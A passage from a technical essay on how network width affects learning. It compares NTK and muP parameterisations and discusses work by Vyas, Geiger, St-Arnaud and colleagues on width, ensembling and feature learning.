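In the one-pass experiments, wider networks did better. Lower variance explains only part of this, because a single wide network also had a lower loss than an ensemble of narrower ones. Vyas and colleagues use "bias of narrower width" to mean the part of the gap that ensembling can't remove. This bias was much larger than the variance for narrow networks, and it was larger on harder tasks.

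A difference in training may explain why this result seems to contradict Geiger and colleagues, whose ensembles did almost equally well at every width. Geiger and colleagues trained on 10,000 images until the networks fitted all of them. In the one-pass experiments, training stopped while there was still much to learn, so a network that learns more slowly ends with a higher loss even if it would eventually catch up.

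The explanation that Vyas and colleagues propose is indeed about the speed of learning. They first studied lazy networks that learned a quadratic function from a steady supply of new data. If one averages the empirical NTK over many initialisations and takes its eigenfunctions, the loss at time $t$ is approximately

$$L(t)=\sum_k c_k^2\,e^{-2\lambda_k t},$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the eigenvalue of eigenfunction $k$ and $c_k^2$ is the share of the target that lies along it. Width could affect the eigenvalues, the shares or both. In their measurements the eigenvalues hardly depended on width, but narrow networks had more of the target along eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues, which take longer to learn.

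For instance, suppose a kernel has two eigenvalues, 1 and 0.1. In a wide network, 90% of the target lies along the fast eigenfunction, and in a narrow one, 80% does. At time 5, both networks have almost none of the fast part left to learn and about 37% of the slow part. The wide network's loss is then 3.7% of its initial value, and the narrow network's is 7.4%. Averaging more narrow networks wouldn't help, since these shares are already those of the average kernel.

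The after-kernels of the residual networks on CIFAR-5m showed the same pattern. Their eigenvalues were nearly identical at all widths, and the kernels of wider networks matched the labels slightly better. This supports the explanation outside the lazy regime. But an after-kernel describes the network only at the end of training, and Vyas and colleagues found that strong feature learning can reduce the effect.

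Vyas and colleagues found the exception to "wider is better" when they trained networks for many passes over 50,000 images from CIFAR-5m with half of the labels made noisy. The networks clearly overfitted, and some ensembles of narrower networks had a lower test loss than ensembles of wider ones. Repeated passes over 200,000 images with clean labels caused no such problem, and the differences in test performance nearly disappeared at large widths. Vyas and colleagues conjecture that ensembles of narrower networks can do better only when training repeats its data. Wider networks may fit the wrong labels sooner, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

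### What finite width contributes

*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) attributes feature learning to finite width. In the textbook's infinite-width limit, a network of any depth is a linear model with random features. The book adds, "Luckily, finite-width networks are not kernel methods." Attributing feature learning to finite width is correct for the book's parameterisation, where widening a network both lowers the variance and weakens feature learning.

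The rising test errors in the 2022 width curves fit this description. At $\alpha=1$, going from 64 to 1,024 channels raises $\alpha\sqrt w$ from 8 to 32. Keeping feature learning equally strong at the larger width would require lowering $\alpha$ to 0.25.

In 2023 Vyas and colleagues widened convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 under both parameterisations. Wider networks did worse under the NTK parameterisation but not under muP, as in the 2024 blog post by Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan. They also found that the kernels matched the labels less well in the wider NTK networks. Those networks had the same number of neurons as their muP counterparts, so width itself can't have caused their higher error.

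For any finite network in the NTK parameterisation, then, a more suitable infinite-width comparison than the NTK is the limit reached by lowering $\alpha$ as the width grows, so that $\alpha\sqrt w$ stays at its value in the finite network. Networks scaled in this way do not converge to the NTK. A finite network that beats the NTK may still do worse than this limit.

Feature-learning limits aren't always better. In the experiments of Geiger and colleagues, fully connected networks mostly did better with lazy training, and for those tasks the NTK may be close to the best infinite-width choice. There is also no proof that test error in muP never rises with width. The noisy-label result is a counterexample for ensembles, and most of the evidence for "wider is better" comes from single passes through the data, where the networks never fit a training set perfectly.

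### Whether the NTK limit learns features after all

St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, dispute the usual claim that features stay fixed in the NTK limit. They accept that each neuron's change vanishes, but argue that the changes add up over a layer and that a sharp division between lazy training and feature learning is too simple.

They trained ReLU networks on a text dataset and measured how far the last hidden layer moved:

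| Measure | Width 10,000 | Width 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the whole layer's change | 4.90 | 10.56 |
| Largest change in a single neuron | 0.096 | 0.138 |

The NTK limit predicts a nonzero change in the whole layer, because if each of $w$ neurons moves by about $1/\sqrt w$, the squares of these movements add up to order 1. It also predicts that the first row levels off as width grows, so the average movement per neuron should fall by a factor of $\sqrt3$ when the width triples. But dividing the first row by $\sqrt w$ shows that this average rose from 0.049 at the smaller width to 0.061 at the larger. Evidently these networks were not following the limit yet, or their training settings didn't scale as the limit requires. Two widths are too few to tell which, and the measurements are weak evidence about infinite width in either case.

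St-Arnaud and colleagues also offer a proof that the inner product of two inputs' hidden activations still changes during training as the layer's width $w$ grows. Yang and Hu proved that a different quantity, the inner product divided by the width, stays fixed. The undivided inner product is of order $w$ and changes by order 1. At width 10,000, an inner product of about 10,000 might change by 1, or 0.01%. Such a change makes almost no difference to which inputs count as similar in a later task that uses these activations as features.

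They also object that Yang and Hu's word experiment used a linear network with one hidden layer. In that network, the vectors of different words start out unrelated and stay unrelated in the NTK limit, so accuracy on analogies is close to zero. With ReLU neurons and a second hidden layer, even random activations would reflect some similarities between inputs. This is a fair criticism of the experiment as a test of NTK features in general, but it doesn't affect the classification theorem, which covers nonlinear networks of any depth.

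A comment on the forum post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* raised a similar objection, that combinations of neurons might change even if single neurons don't. The post's author agreed that some do, including the output itself. In almost every other combination the small changes cancel, so a new task that depends on the same features in a different way would gain little from the first round of training.

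### Limits in which depth or training time also grows

All of these limits keep the depth and the number of training steps fixed while the width goes to infinity. If depth grows afterwards, the NTK runs into a different problem. For ReLU networks and inputs of length 1, St-Arnaud and colleagues show that the kernel, rescaled so that each input has similarity 1 to itself, approaches a similarity of 1/4 between any two different inputs. Putting those values into the kernel regression formula gives every new input the same prediction,

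$$f(x)=\frac{y_1+\dots+y_n}{n+3},$$

which is nearly the average label. They propose to avoid this by limiting the depth according to how close together the training inputs are, and by stopping training early. This can keep a deep NTK useful as a kernel, but the kernel remains fixed.

*Tensor Programs VI* (2023) studies feature-learning networks as their depth goes to infinity. In one experiment, linear networks with 64 layers and widths from 128 to 8,192 trained on handwritten digits for up to ten steps. As the width grew, the size of the layers' outputs converged to the values the theory predicts for infinite width. A second experiment varied the depth from 16 to 512 layers to test whether those infinite-width values also converge as depth increases. Training linear networks for ten steps tests the calculations but doesn't show whether very deep networks generalise better.

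Training time may matter more in practice, because people usually train larger language models on more text. The results of Vyas and colleagues hold for a fixed amount of training and don't cover limits in which training time grows with width. Since narrower networks leave the common loss curve earlier, a model twice as wide but trained for much longer could end up further from its infinite-width limit than the narrower model was.

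The kernel regime has the same limitation. Yang and Hu cite a simple model in which a network trained with a large learning rate leaves the kernel regime after a number of steps that grows as the logarithm of the width. For any fixed number of steps, a wide enough network of this kind stays in the kernel regime. But the logarithm only doubles when the width goes from 1,000 to a million, so a network of any practical width could leave it early in training.
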